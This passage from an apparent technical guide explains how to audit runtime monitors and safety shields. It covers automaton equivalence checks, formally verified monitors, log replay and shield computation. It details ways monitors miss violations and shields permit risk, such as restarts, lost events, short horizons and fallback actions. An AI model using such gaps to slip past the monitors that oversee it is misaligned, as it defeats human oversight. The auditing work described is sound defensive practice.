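Between the written rule and the running monitor, programmers may have translated an automaton into code by hand, optimised it and patched it after a false alarm. Any of these changes can alter which traces the monitor flags. An auditor can check a monitor that is already in service in five steps:

1. Establish what is running. The program, the specification and the labelling function each need a version number and a cryptographic fingerprint of the file.
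2. Obtain the monitor's automaton, or extract it from the code.
3. Build a reference automaton from the specification and compare the two.
4. Replay stored logs and compare the results with the verdicts the monitor gave at the time.
5. Examine individual verdicts, starting with the violations.

If the supplier has only code, a program can often recover the automaton from it. The program starts the monitor, records the contents of its memory and tries every event. It treats any new memory contents as a new state, tries every event from that state too, and stops when no event produces a new one. For a correct three-state monitor of Rule B, this takes twelve trials. A monitor that also counts its alarms or stores the time keeps producing new contents, so the auditor has to leave out such variables and show that they cannot affect a verdict.

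The reference automaton should come from a different tool than the one that produced the monitor, because a bug in a shared tool could put the same mistake in both. Spot can print its automata as plain text, which makes them easy to pass to a comparison program.

### Finding a trace on which two monitors disagree

Two automata are equivalent if they flag exactly the same traces. To test this for deterministic automata, a program runs both on the same events and keeps track of the pair of states they are in. Let p be a state of the reference automaton R and q a state of the deployed automaton D. The combined automaton moves on an event e by

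$$\delta\big((p,q),e\big)=\big(\delta_R(p,e),\,\delta_D(q,e)\big),$$

and a pair counts as marked if exactly one of p and q is marked. The combined automaton therefore accepts exactly the traces on which the two monitors disagree. The program explores the pairs in order of their distance from the start. If it never reaches a marked pair, the monitors are equivalent. Otherwise, the path to the first marked pair is a shortest trace on which they disagree, and that trace is the auditor's finding. For monitors with three or four verdicts, the program marks every pair whose verdicts differ.

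Suppose the hospital's programmer implemented Rule B with a flag called `approved`. An approval sets the flag, and the monitor raises an alarm at a send if a read has occurred and the flag is unset. The programmer forgot to clear the flag at the next read, so one approval covers all later reads. This monitor has a fourth state, *exempt*, which it enters at the first approval and never leaves. The table gives the reference automaton's state first and the deployed monitor's second.

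| Pair of states | After r | After s | After a | After o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *clear*, *clear* | *approval needed*, *approval needed* | No change | *clear*, *exempt* | No change |
| *approval needed*, *approval needed* | No change | *violated*, *violated* | *clear*, *exempt* | No change |
| *clear*, *exempt* | *approval needed*, *exempt* | No change | No change | No change |
| *approval needed*, *exempt* | No change | *violated*, *exempt* | *clear*, *exempt* | No change |

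The only reachable disagreement is the pair (*violated*, *exempt*), and the shortest trace to it is `a r s`. The monitors agree on the other 83 traces of one to three events, so a few hand-picked tests could easily have missed the fault.

The supplier may answer that an approval given in advance was always supposed to count. The auditor can then search for the shortest disagreement in which a read comes before the first approval. The result is `r a r s`, where the monitor accepted an approval given between two reads as covering the second read too. This clearly violates a rule that requires an approval since the last read. After the repair, the auditor should run the comparison again, because each run finds only one shortest trace and the monitor may have other faults.

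When the supplier will release neither the automaton nor the code, testing can still show whether the monitor matches its specification, provided the number of states has a known limit. Two inequivalent deterministic automata with m and n states always disagree on some trace of at most m + n − 2 events. If the deployed monitor has at most ten states, the auditor needs to try every trace of eleven events and compare the verdicts after each event. There are 4,194,304 such traces, which a computer can run quickly. But the auditor has only the supplier's word for the limit of ten, and a monitor that stops working after its thousandth event would pass the test despite having far more states than that.

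### Why nondeterminism makes the comparison hard

For two deterministic automata, the search visits at most mn pairs. John Hopcroft and Richard Karp's 1971 method merges states as it goes and needs fewer than m + n merges. Even the simple search usually visits far fewer than mn pairs. For Rule A with k = 20, mn is more than a trillion, but if both automata are minimal and correct, each state of one occurs with only one state of the other, so the search visits 1,048,577 pairs.

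If the automata are nondeterministic, the program has to track the set of states each one could be in, rather than a single state, because a monitor misses a violation only if all of its runs fail to accept. There can be $2^m \cdot 2^n$ pairs of such sets, and the shortest input on which the automata disagree can be exponentially long.

The problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input and is at least as hard as every other problem that can. A program can stay within this bound by guessing a disagreement one event at a time and storing only the two current sets, which take m + n bits, and a counter that limits the length of the guess. Savitch's theorem then removes the need to guess, at most squaring the memory used.

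Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1972 why a fast equivalence check for nondeterministic automata is unlikely to exist. For any computer with limited memory, we can build a small nondeterministic automaton that accepts every text except a correct record of that computer reaching the answer "yes". The automaton guesses where the record contains an error and checks only that place. It accepts all texts exactly when the computer never answers "yes". A fast check of whether it is equivalent to the one-state automaton that accepts everything would therefore quickly solve any problem that a computer with limited memory can solve.

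If only the deployed monitor is nondeterministic, checking for false alarms still takes little computation. A false alarm needs just one accepting run on a trace that the reference does not flag, so the search can follow single runs. Searching for missed violations takes much more computation, and auditors care more about these than about false alarms. This is another reason to make the monitor deterministic first where its size allows.

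### Monitors proved correct in a proof assistant

Comparing automata checks one monitor for one rule. An alternative is to prove once that a general monitoring program is correct for every rule it accepts. *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, by Joshua Schneider (not the author of *Enforceable Security Policies*), Basin and colleagues, does this in Isabelle, a proof assistant whose small, well-understood kernel checks every proof step. Their monitor, VeriMon, accepts rules with time limits and data, so the hospital could require an approval for the specific record being sent. VeriMon reports each position where a formula holds, together with the data involved. To find violations, the user therefore enters the forbidden condition, which for Rule B is the past-time formula $s \wedge (\neg a\,\mathsf{S}\,r)$.

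The proof shows that everything VeriMon reports is correct, no matter how the trace continues. It also shows that if the events so far already settle a result, VeriMon will eventually report it, though perhaps only after further events. For a rule about the past, such as this form of Rule B, there is no delay.

Both results require that time-stamps never decrease and that the monitor's stored state matches the whole trace so far, and a running system can break either condition. The theorem also doesn't cover the code around the algorithm. Isabelle generated about 2,800 lines of OCaml code from the proved definitions. The programs that read formulas and logs came from MonPoly, an older unverified monitor, and about 130 lines of unverified code connect the parts. An auditor also has to trust Isabelle's code generator and the OCaml compiler.

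Verification made the monitor slower. On one formula with past and future operators, VeriMon processed about 4,000 events per second and MonPoly 23,000. Even the slower rate, more than 300 million events a day, is fast enough for an auditor who works from stored logs, so the hospital may keep a fast monitor in service and let the auditor check its verdicts with VeriMon afterwards.

Schneider and colleagues used VeriMon in a similar way to look for faults in two established tools, MonPoly and DejaVu. For each combination of formula size and number of variables, they generated 1,000 random formulas and ran each on four random traces of 20 to 100 time-points. MonPoly had two errors. It could report a violation at a nonexistent position at the end of a trace, and it mishandled certain "since" formulas in a heavily optimised part of its code. DejaVu differed from VeriMon in three ways, one of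 which followed from a change in the meaning of formulas that its developers had documented. Two monitors can therefore disagree without either having a bug, so the auditor should first check that both use the same semantics for the formula.

Later proofs cover more kinds of rule. Dardinier, Heimes and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of an Optimized Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*, added regular expressions and operations such as sums. Amjad and colleagues used Isabelle to prove that progression gives the right three-valued verdicts, which Bauer and Falcone had claimed without proof. Their result requires a sufficiently powerful simplifier. Because it concerns the method, a supplier who cites it still has to show that the deployed program implements that method. The same applies to the machine-checked monitors now appearing for language-model agents.

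### Verdicts that come with a proof

A verified monitor gives correct verdicts but may not show the user what caused them. In *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic*, Lima, Herasimau and colleagues present Explanator2, a monitor that outputs a proof with every verdict. A small separate program, which they verified in Isabelle, checks each proof. The monitor itself is unverified, so a bug may cause it to produce a faulty proof, but the checker will reject that proof.

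On the trace r o s, the proof that somebody broke Rule B uses four facts about the trace:

- event 3 is a send;
- event 1 is a read;
- event 2 is not an approval;
- event 3 is not an approval.

Four more steps combine these into the formula $s \wedge (\neg a\,\mathsf{S}\,r)$. Explanator2 looks for a proof with the fewest steps, so if there were several reads, it would point to the latest one. The proof still has to cover every event between the read and the send, and each adds two steps. If the send comes 1,000 events after the read, the proof has 2,004 steps, most of which confirm that an event was not an approval.

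Lima and colleagues proved that their rules of inference are sound and complete, so every correct verdict has a proof and no wrong verdict does. The monitor outputs a proof whether or not the formula holds. An auditor should therefore confirm that every position in the trace has a valid proof, because checking only the alarms would not catch a monitor that misses violations.

*Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel) extended the method to rules about data. In its example, an author may publish a file only if one of the author's managers approved it within the previous seven days. On day 10, Charlie publishes file 152, which a manager, Mallory, had approved on day 0. Only the events of days 4 and 10 fall within the seven days, and the proof shows that nobody approved file 152 on either day. The checker can verify this for infinitely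 many possible names because all names that do not occur in the trace behave alike, so one proof covers that whole group.

Two other publications on day 10 break the rule. Alice and Charlie each publish file 163, which Merlin approved on day 4. Merlin was never Alice's manager, and he stopped being Charlie's that same day. The proof about file 152 covers neither case, because one breach is enough to show that the rule failed. An auditor who wants a complete list can get one by leaving the author and the file as free variables in the formula, so that the monitor explains the result for every combination of author and file.

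The tool for this version, WhyMon, comes with the Isabelle source of its checker. Users can generate the checker's code from that source in a few minutes and should get a file identical to the one supplied, so they don't have to trust the supplied copy. In the architecture that Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel describe, the checker belongs to the command-line version, while the browser interface runs its own JavaScript version of the monitor. An auditor who needs checked verdicts should therefore use the command line.

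A valid proof still depends on the events that the monitor received. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) links every violation to the observed facts behind it and states that its verdicts are relative to the captured trace. If the labelling function mislabelled a chat message as an approval, that approval will appear in the proof as an observed fact.

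### What a log must hold for replay

Replaying a log means running the reference monitor on the stored events and comparing its verdicts with the deployed monitor's original ones. This tests the deployed monitor under the conditions in which it ran, including restarts and updates, which a comparison of automata leaves out. Couvrat (2026), in *How we continuously validate formal specifications in production*, reports that Datadog, which sells monitoring software, continuously checks its production systems against formal specifications, and that this exposed a subtle bug that ordinary tests had missed.

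For replay, the log needs to contain:

- the raw records and the letters the labelling function made from them, with consecutive numbers that the source system assigned;
- the versions and fingerprints of the specification, the labelling function and the monitor, with the moment at which each came into force;
- every verdict, with the number of the event that produced it;
- every start and stop of the monitor, with the state in which it resumed;
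- a marker that shows whether the trace ended or only the recording did.

Without that marker, a replay may report a missed deadline only because the recording stopped early.

Four faults show what these items are for. All of them concern Rule B, and in each case the monitor's automaton is correct.

| Fault | What happened | Original verdict | Verdict on replay | What reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
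| An approval gets lost before it reaches the monitor and the log | r a s | Violated | Violated | A missing event number |
| A send and an approval change places on the way to both | r s a | Undecided | Undecided | Event numbers out of order |
| The monitor restarts in *clear* after the read | r s | Undecided | Violated | The two verdicts differ |
| Someone changes the rule so that advance approvals count, but keeps the version number | a r s | Violated | Undecided | The two verdicts differ, and so do the fingerprints |

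In the first two cases, replay repeats the mistake because the log contains the same wrong events that the monitor received. Only the numbers from the source reveal it. Without a replay, the restart would go unnoticed, since the automaton is correct and the monitor gave no alarm. VeriMon's correctness theorem would not help either, because after the restart the stored state no longer matches the whole trace.

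In the fourth case, a replay without fingerprints would make the original monitor look faulty even though it had correctly applied the rule in force at the time. If the log held no verdicts, nobody would notice the change.

Late events do less harm if the monitor is designed to handle them. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) proves that its monitor gives only correct verdicts on such events, each as soon as the observations determine it. The monitor needs reliable timestamps, so it does not repair a trace in which the clocks disagree.

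Auditors can still draw definite conclusions from a log with gaps. *Validating System Executions with the TLA+ Tools* (Chamayou, Loillier and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for systems that run on several machines. Each machine logs its own events, a program merges the logs, and a checker works out the set T of behaviours that fit the merged log. The checker then tests whether T overlaps with S, the set of behaviours that the specification allows. If the two sets don't overlap, the system broke the specification.

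For Rule B, the auditor can do the same by tracking every state the machine could be in. After a gap of unknown length, it could be in any of the three. If the log resumes with r s, the machine can't be in *clear* after the read and can only be in *violated* after the send, so there was a violation whatever the gap contained. If the log resumes with s alone, the machine may be in *clear* or *violated*, so the auditor can't tell whether there was a violation. The log would still pass Chamayou and colleagues' test, because at least one possible behaviour obeys the rule. An auditor who wants to show that the system complied must also test whether any behaviour in T breaks the rule.

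### Record-keeping duties in the EU and in aviation

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the system is on the market. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as emergency triage of patients, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A program that only files hospital records and sends messages may fall into neither group.

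A log can meet these duties and still be useless for replay, because Article 12 does not mention event numbers, fingerprints of the specification or verdicts. The six-month minimum also allows older records to be deleted. If the log begins in July, the auditor does not know whether a read in June was still awaiting approval, so Rule B's machine could start in *clear* or in *approval needed*. The first read or approval in the log settles this, but the auditor cannot give a verdict on a message sent before then. Saving the monitor's state whenever old records are deleted solves the problem, and for Rule B that state is a single word.

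ASTM F3269 is a standard practice for run-time assurance of aircraft functions that are too complex for the usual certification methods, such as learned controllers. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with fixed limits, and when the complex function is about to exceed them, a switch hands control to a simpler recovery function. The safety argument then depends mainly on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, so the demanding checks apply to those parts. A fault like the forgotten `approved` flag would be more serious in this system than in the hospital's log, because the switch acts on the monitor's verdict immediately. If the monitor misses a violation, the complex function stays in control.

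## Inspecting safety filters that permit several actions

Unlike a monitor, which can wait until something breaks the rule, a shield has to act while a safe choice remains. It often permits several actions in the same state and leaves the choice to the policy, so an auditor has to check whether every permitted action is safe and whether the shield blocks more than it needs to.

### How a program computes a shield

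The program needs a deterministic automaton for the rule and a model of the environment, which lists the states that can follow each action. It runs the two side by side as a product, so each state of the product records both the situation in the environment and the state of the rule's automaton. Then it works backwards from the violations:

1. Keep every state in which the trace has not yet broken the rule.
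2. Remove each state that has no safe action. An action is safe if every state that could follow it is still in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round removes nothing.
4. In each remaining state, permit every safe action.

Write Post(x, a) for the states that can follow action a in state x, and $W_0$ for the set from step 1. Then

$$W_{i+1}=\{x\in W_i \mid \mathrm{Post}(x,a)\subseteq W_i \text{ for some action } a\}.$$

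The rounds must end because there are finitely many states and every round except the last removes at least one. If $W$ is the set of states that remain, the shield permits action $a$ in state $x$ exactly when $\mathrm{Post}(x,a)\subseteq W$.

The removals can spread to states far from the violation. Suppose the hospital adds a second rule alongside Rule B, requiring a message to be sent within three events of every read. Approvals come from outside and may never arrive, so an agent that has opened a record may reach the deadline with no choice but to break one of the two rules. The program first removes the state at the deadline, then the states before it, and finally the state directly after the read. The resulting shield forbids the agent to open any record. The two rules cause this, although it looks like a bug in the shield.

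*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* gives the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never fill up completely. Up to two litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and the valve has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to six litres can flow in before the valve can close again. That would bring a tank at 93 litres to 99 at most, but could fill one at 94.

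A shield computed in this way blocks as little as possible. If it permitted one more action, the environment could respond in a way that makes a violation unavoidable. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proves that a least restrictive correct shield exists for games between an agent and its environment, and that this construction produces it. The result is relative to the model, so if the model includes an outcome that never happens in reality, the shield may block a harmless action.

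An auditor should also check that the shield stays on after training. When a shield replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, the policy may never learn to avoid the unsafe actions. It can even learn to prefer them, because they may be credited with the reward for the safe replacements. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* therefore requires this kind of shield during both learning and use.

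### A vehicle in front of an obstacle

A vehicle drives towards a fixed obstacle. At each step it chooses a new speed v, which can be one unit lower than its current speed, the same, or one unit higher, and then moves v units. It collides if the distance d falls to zero or below. If the vehicle chooses speed v now and slows by one unit at every later step, it travels

$$v+(v-1)+\dots+1=\frac{v(v+1)}{2}$$

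units before it stops. The shield should therefore permit speed v exactly when d is greater than v(v+1)/2.

The general procedure finds the same rule without the formula. With a top speed of 4, it removes these states, where "speed" is the current speed, before the vehicle chooses:

| Round | At speed 2 | At speed 3 | At speed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d = 1 | d = 1, 2 | d = 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | None | d = 3 | d = 4, 5 |
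| 3 | None | None | d = 6 |

At speed 3 and distance 3, for example, the vehicle can slow to 2, which leaves a distance of 1. This avoids an immediate collision, so the first round keeps the state. But the first round removes the state with speed 2 and distance 1, so the second round removes the state with speed 3 and distance 3. The fourth round removes nothing, and no round removes a state with speed 0 or 1.

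From speed 2, the vehicle can choose 1, 2 or 3, with stopping distances of 1, 3 and 6 units.

| Distance | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Permit | Permit | Block |
| 3 | Permit | Block | Block |

At distance 5, choosing speed 3 would leave the vehicle two units from the obstacle. It could then slow only to speed 2, so it would hit the obstacle. At distance 3, even staying at speed 2 is too fast, because it leaves one unit and the vehicle moves at least one unit in the next step.

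Shields usually come as lookup tables. For distances from 1 to 100 and speeds from 0 to 10, this shield's table has 1,100 rows, and in 165 of them the vehicle has no safe choice left. An auditor can check any row by hand, but one correct row is no evidence that the next is correct. If the programmer had written "at least" instead of "greater than", only 29 rows would change, and an auditor who checked 50 rows at random would miss all of them about one time in four. A single test of the one-line rule at distance 3 would reveal the mistake. The rule also covers distances beyond 100, and the sum above proves it correct.

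### Permitting is different from guessing

Computer scientists call both Rule A's automaton and this shield nondeterministic, but the word means different things in the two cases.

| | Nondeterministic automaton | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| What there is a choice of | Next states for one event | Actions in one state |
| Who chooses | Nobody, since the monitor follows every run | The policy |
| What correctness requires | At least one run accepts each bad trace, and none accepts a good one | Every permitted action is safe |
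| How to make it deterministic | The subset construction | Keep one permitted action in each state |
| Effect on behaviour | None, since it flags the same traces | The policy loses choices |
| Effect on size | Can grow exponentially | Usually shrinks |

When a supplier says it has "determinised" a component, an auditor should ask whether it determinised an automaton or a shield. A determinised automaton must be equivalent to the original, but a determinised shield only has to permit at least one action in each state and none that the original blocked.

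The smallest deterministic shield for the vehicle has a single instruction, which is to slow down. It is safe and needs no table, but the vehicle stops at the first opportunity and stays there. Picking one action per state always preserves a safety rule, because every permitted action was safe, but it can break a rule that requires progress. For example, a vehicle that must eventually reach a charging point may be permitted to stand still in every state. If the program always picks that action, the vehicle will never get there.

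A shield that permits several actions still returns the same set for the same state, so an auditor can reproduce the set from a log. To reproduce the action, the auditor also needs the policy's choice. The log should therefore record the permitted set, the action the policy proposed and the action the system carried out.

### When some risk is acceptable

Suppose the road is slippery and each attempt to slow down fails with probability 0.1, leaving the vehicle's speed unchanged for that step. A moving vehicle might then slide to the obstacle from any distance, so a shield that permits only actions with no risk of collision would never let it start.

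A probabilistic shield permits actions up to a chosen level of risk. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a software library that computes such shields. Let m(y) be the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from state y. The risk of action a in state x is

$$\mathrm{risk}(x,a)=\sum_y P(y\mid x,a)\,m(y),$$

where P(y | x, a) is the probability that y follows. The shield permits the action if this risk is at or below the threshold. The calculation assumes that the policy behaves as safely as possible afterwards.

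From speed 2 on the slippery road, the risks are:

| Distance | Slow down | Keep speed 2 | Speed up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1% | 10.9% | 100% |
| 3 | 10.9% | 100% | 100% |

At distance 3, slowing works with probability 0.9 and leaves the vehicle at speed 1 with two units to go. From there, it collides only if the brakes slip twice in a row. If the first attempt fails, a collision is certain. The risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109.

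With a threshold of 5%, the shield permits only slowing when the distance is 5. At distance 3, every action's risk exceeds the threshold, but the shield still has to permit something. Pranger and Könighofer's library then falls back on the least risky action, which is slowing, with a risk of 10.9%. An auditor who knows only the threshold would wrongly conclude that the shield never permits an action with a risk above 5%. The log should record every use of the fallback.

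The time horizon can also hide risk. Pranger and Könighofer's sample code uses the risk of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. Setting a vehicle's speed to 16 at distance 136 makes a crash certain, even with perfect brakes, but the crash happens only at the sixteenth step. A shield with a 15-step horizon would compute a risk of zero and permit that speed.

Limiting the risk of each action can still leave the total risk unbounded by that limit. Suppose a system can repeatedly take an action that has a 5% chance of causing a violation and otherwise returns it to the same state. Each action is within the threshold because the risk calculation assumes that no more risks will follow. After twenty such actions the probability of a violation is 64%, and after a hundred it is more than 99%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that the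 standard probabilistic shields do not keep the total risk below a limit.

They also prove, with a small example, that no shield can both guarantee such a limit and leave every acceptable policy alone. A fair coin decides which of two rooms the agent enters. Each room has a harmless action and a fatal one, and the rule accepts a total risk of 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms obeys the rule, but a policy that takes it in both has a total risk of 100%. The shield observes only the room the agent has entered. If it permits the fatal action in both rooms, it lets the unacceptable policy through, and if it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an acceptable policy.

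Heck and colleagues propose shields that do guarantee the total, and some of them become more permissive as they process more recorded histories. These shields may permit an action after one history and block it after another, even in the same state. An auditor therefore cannot describe the shield with a table of states, and needs the history to reproduce a decision.

### From a lookup table to a decision tree

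Most tables are too large to read and cannot be summarised by a one-line rule, so a decision tree is a compromise. Each inner node tests the state, such as whether the distance is above 6, and each leaf gives a set of permitted actions. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that builds such trees. The tool splits the table using the test that best separates states with different permitted sets, then repeats this on each part until all the states in a part have the same set. The resulting tree reproduces the whole table exactly unless the user chooses to drop permitted actions, whereas decision trees in machine learning usually generalise from examples and make some errors.

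One of their cases is a car that must keep a safe distance from the car in front and should otherwise stay close to it.

| Form of the same controller | Size |
|---|---|
| Lookup table | About 300,000 lines, 418 MB |
| Binary decision diagram | 1,448 nodes |
| Decision tree with standard questions | 987 nodes |
| Decision tree with questions from physics | 11 nodes |
| Decision tree after picking one action per state | 3 nodes |

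The three-node tree represents a different shield. It only lets the car slow down until it reaches minimum speed, so the car does nothing to stay close to the one in front. The 11-node tree keeps every action the original shield permits. Its main tests come from the equations of motion. One applies the stopping-distance rule to two moving vehicles by checking whether the distance would stay large enough if the car accelerated for one step and then braked, while the car in front braked throughout.

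In the vehicle example, the tree is smaller when its questions can relate distance d to speed v. A tree that splits by speed first and compares d and v only with fixed numbers needs 79 nodes for speeds from 0 to 10. If the tree can also compare d with v(v+1)/2, it needs only three questions, which are whether the vehicle can accelerate, whether it can keep its speed and whether it can slow down, plus special cases for the highest and lowest speeds.

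Ashok and colleagues' other results are less relevant to auditing shields. They report a tree of 97 nodes for a traffic controller with more than 16 million states, but only after picking among the permitted actions. For a truck with a trailer, the best tree was larger than a decision diagram even after this simplification, with 31,499 nodes compared to 18,186.

### Explanations on three levels

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses dtControl to split the explanation of a shield into smaller trees. The method first sorts the states into four categories. In a safe state, every action is within the risk threshold. In a critical state, only some actions are. In a dangerous state, no action is, but no violation has happened yet. In an unsafe state, the violation has happened. For the vehicle with perfect brakes at speed 2, distances from 7 up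 are safe, 2 to 6 are critical, 1 is dangerous and 0 is unsafe.

The explanation then has three levels:

1. One tree for the whole shield sorts states into the four categories.
2. For each critical or dangerous leaf of that tree, a local tree gives the permitted actions.
3. For one blocked action in one state, a third tree shows traces that lead to a violation even if the agent takes the safest action at every later step. It contains enough of them for their total probability to reach the threshold.

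At distance 5 and speed 2, the first tree would classify the vehicle's state as critical, and the second would list speeds 1 and 2 as permitted. If an operator asked why speed 3 was not permitted, the third would show that it leaves a distance of two units and that even the hardest braking then ends in a collision.

Rieder and colleagues tested the method on grids of slippery ice, a simulated highway and an aircraft taxiing along a centreline. The car keeps a fixed speed in some highway cases and can change speed in others.

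| Case | Lookup table | One tree for everything | Top tree | Local trees, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing on slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

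In the largest case, a table of 232,216 entries was reduced to either a single tree of 555 nodes or a top tree of 57 nodes with local trees of about 45 nodes each. The paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes for this case, with just under 70 nodes for the top tree and an average of 36 for the local trees. The hierarchy clearly helps in this case and in the one with two lanes and variable speed. It helps little or not at all in both fixed-speed cases and on slippery ground, because the top tree is almost as large as the single tree that already gives the permitted actions.

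A local tree can also be much larger than the average. With two lanes and variable speed, one local tree has 81 nodes and the others are small. An operator who needs an explanation in that part of the shield gets a tree not much smaller than the full tree, which has 113 nodes.

An operator checking one situation reads one path through two trees, but an auditor reviewing the whole shield has to read all the local trees. The single tree may be better for a complete review, because the hierarchy can easily be larger. A binary tree with 57 nodes has 29 leaves, and if just twelve of them needed local trees of average size, the hierarchy would have about 598 nodes, more than the single tree.

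The trees' small sizes depend on hand-written questions, such as how much distance would remain if the car accelerated. Rieder and colleagues report that the largest highway tree is large because of a few special cases involving lane changes. Another hand-written question would shrink it drastically, but finding that question takes more knowledge of the problem. They leave generating such questions automatically to future work. An auditor should check the definition of each question as carefully as the tree, since a node labelled "safe braking distance" is misleading if the formula behind it is wrong.

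Nobody has yet shown that people understand these trees. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by the number of nodes and leave a user study to later work. A small tree with obscure questions may be harder to follow than a larger one with plain questions. One useful study would be to give auditors shields with planted errors and count how many they find with each kind of tree.

### Shields for continuous systems

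The vehicle moves in whole units, but real distances and speeds vary continuously. A hybrid system combines continuous change with sudden events, such as a ball that flies through the air and then bounces. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that computes shields for such systems. The tool divides each variable's range into intervals, forming a grid of cells, and applies the removal procedure to the cells. An action is safe in a cell only if every cell it can lead to is still in the set.

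Neighbouring cells often permit the same actions, so a second program merges them into larger rectangular regions without changing which actions each cell permits.

| System | Cells | Regions |
|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball that a player must keep in the air | 1,430,000 | 2,972 |
| Circuit that raises a voltage | 136,800 | 571 |
| Random walk against a deadline | 40,000 | 60 |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 |

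The reduction for the ball is large, but half of the cells are easy to merge because they describe a ball that has already come to rest, which is the violation itself. The resulting binary tree, with 2,972 leaves and 5,943 nodes, is still too large to read. It has ten times as many nodes as the single tree for the largest highway case. The reduction is enough for Brorholt and colleagues' main aim, which is to fit shields on small devices.

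The tool simulates an action from sample points in each cell to estimate which cells it can lead to, because no algorithm can determine this exactly for most hybrid systems. The samples may miss a dangerous outcome, and the shield may then permit an action that it should block, so the tool doesn't prove that its shields are safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore tested each shield in 10,000 simulated runs and found no violation. For the ball, this puts the probability of an unsafe run below 0.053% with 99% confidence. Each run lasts two minutes, so this bound would allow about 139 failures in a year of continuous play.

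The results of those runs also depend on which policy chooses the actions. The reported figure for the ball comes from a policy that had learned to hit it as seldom as possible. Another policy might use permitted actions that this one avoids. To test the shield itself, an auditor should also run a policy that deliberately picks the most dangerous permitted action.

Two settings are worth checking before any simulation. The first is whether leaving the grid counts as safe. The user decides this, and for the ball, treating it as safe gives a more permissive shield. The second is which variables the user leaves out of the grid, since the tool gives these their initial values. Brorholt and colleagues warn that a poor choice here can make the shield unsound. For example, if the user left out a variable for the state of the road and its initial value was "dry", the shield would permit dry-road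 speeds in the rain.

### Testing the model behind a readable shield

A shield computed from a wrong model can be as readable as one computed from a correct model. Suppose the vehicle's brakes need two steps to take one unit off its speed. At distance 5 the shield permits speed 2, which takes the vehicle to distance 3. The vehicle then starts to brake, but it covers two more units before its speed drops to 1, and it hits the obstacle on the next step. The rule d > v(v+1)/2 is still short and its proof is still valid, but the proof assumes brakes that take one unit off the speed in a single step.

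In the highway case with three lanes and variable speed, Rieder and colleagues set the permitted risk to zero, but a small number of crashes still occurred during shielded training. They attribute the crashes to inaccuracies in the model. In the same case, a table of 232,216 entries became a top tree of 57 nodes.

Reading the shield can still expose errors in the model. Ashok and colleagues' 11-node tree for the car was clear enough to reveal a bug in the original model. But a reader will notice only permissions that look odd, and permitting speed 2 at distance 5 looks normal to anyone who hasn't measured the brakes, so each assumption needs its own test.

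| Assumption about the vehicle | Test |
|---|---|
| Braking takes one unit off the speed at every step | Brake from every speed on dry and wet roads, and record the speed after each step |
| The distance sensor is right | Compare its readings with a measured distance, especially near 1, 3, 6 and 10 units |
| The obstacle does not move | Search the logs for distances that shrink faster than the vehicle moves |
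| Brakes slip in 10% of attempts, independently of each other | Count the slips, and count separately how often one follows another |

Small errors matter most near the limits. If the vehicle is three units from the obstacle and the sensor reads four, the shield permits speed 2 and a collision becomes unavoidable. In a good track test, therefore, a soft obstacle sits just beyond the stopping distance for each speed, and the vehicle takes the fastest speed the shield permits and then brakes as hard as possible. If the model is right, the vehicle stops one unit short every time.

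The program that translates sensor readings into states of the model needs a separate test. Pranger and Könighofer leave the user to supply this program, along with the model, the rule and the threshold. The program has the same role as a monitor's labelling function, and the same kind of error can make a correct shield fail.

To show with 95% confidence that brakes slip in fewer than one attempt in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a slip. Even then, the tester learns little about how often slips happen in a row. In the model, two consecutive slips have a probability of 1%. On a patch of ice, a second slip is much more likely after a first, so the true probability could be several times higher even if the overall slip rate is the same. If nobody can measure a probability well enough, the modeller can replace it with an opponent that always chooses the worst outcome, an option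 Pranger and Könighofer's library supports. The shield then blocks more actions but no longer depends on that probability.

Many assumptions about the environment are rules on traces, so a monitor can check them. For example, "whenever the vehicle brakes from speed 3, its next speed is 2" is a regular specification. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, the model of the environment is already a deterministic automaton that reads actions and observations. An auditor can run this automaton on old logs before the shield is deployed, and any trace it rejects shows that the model is wrong.

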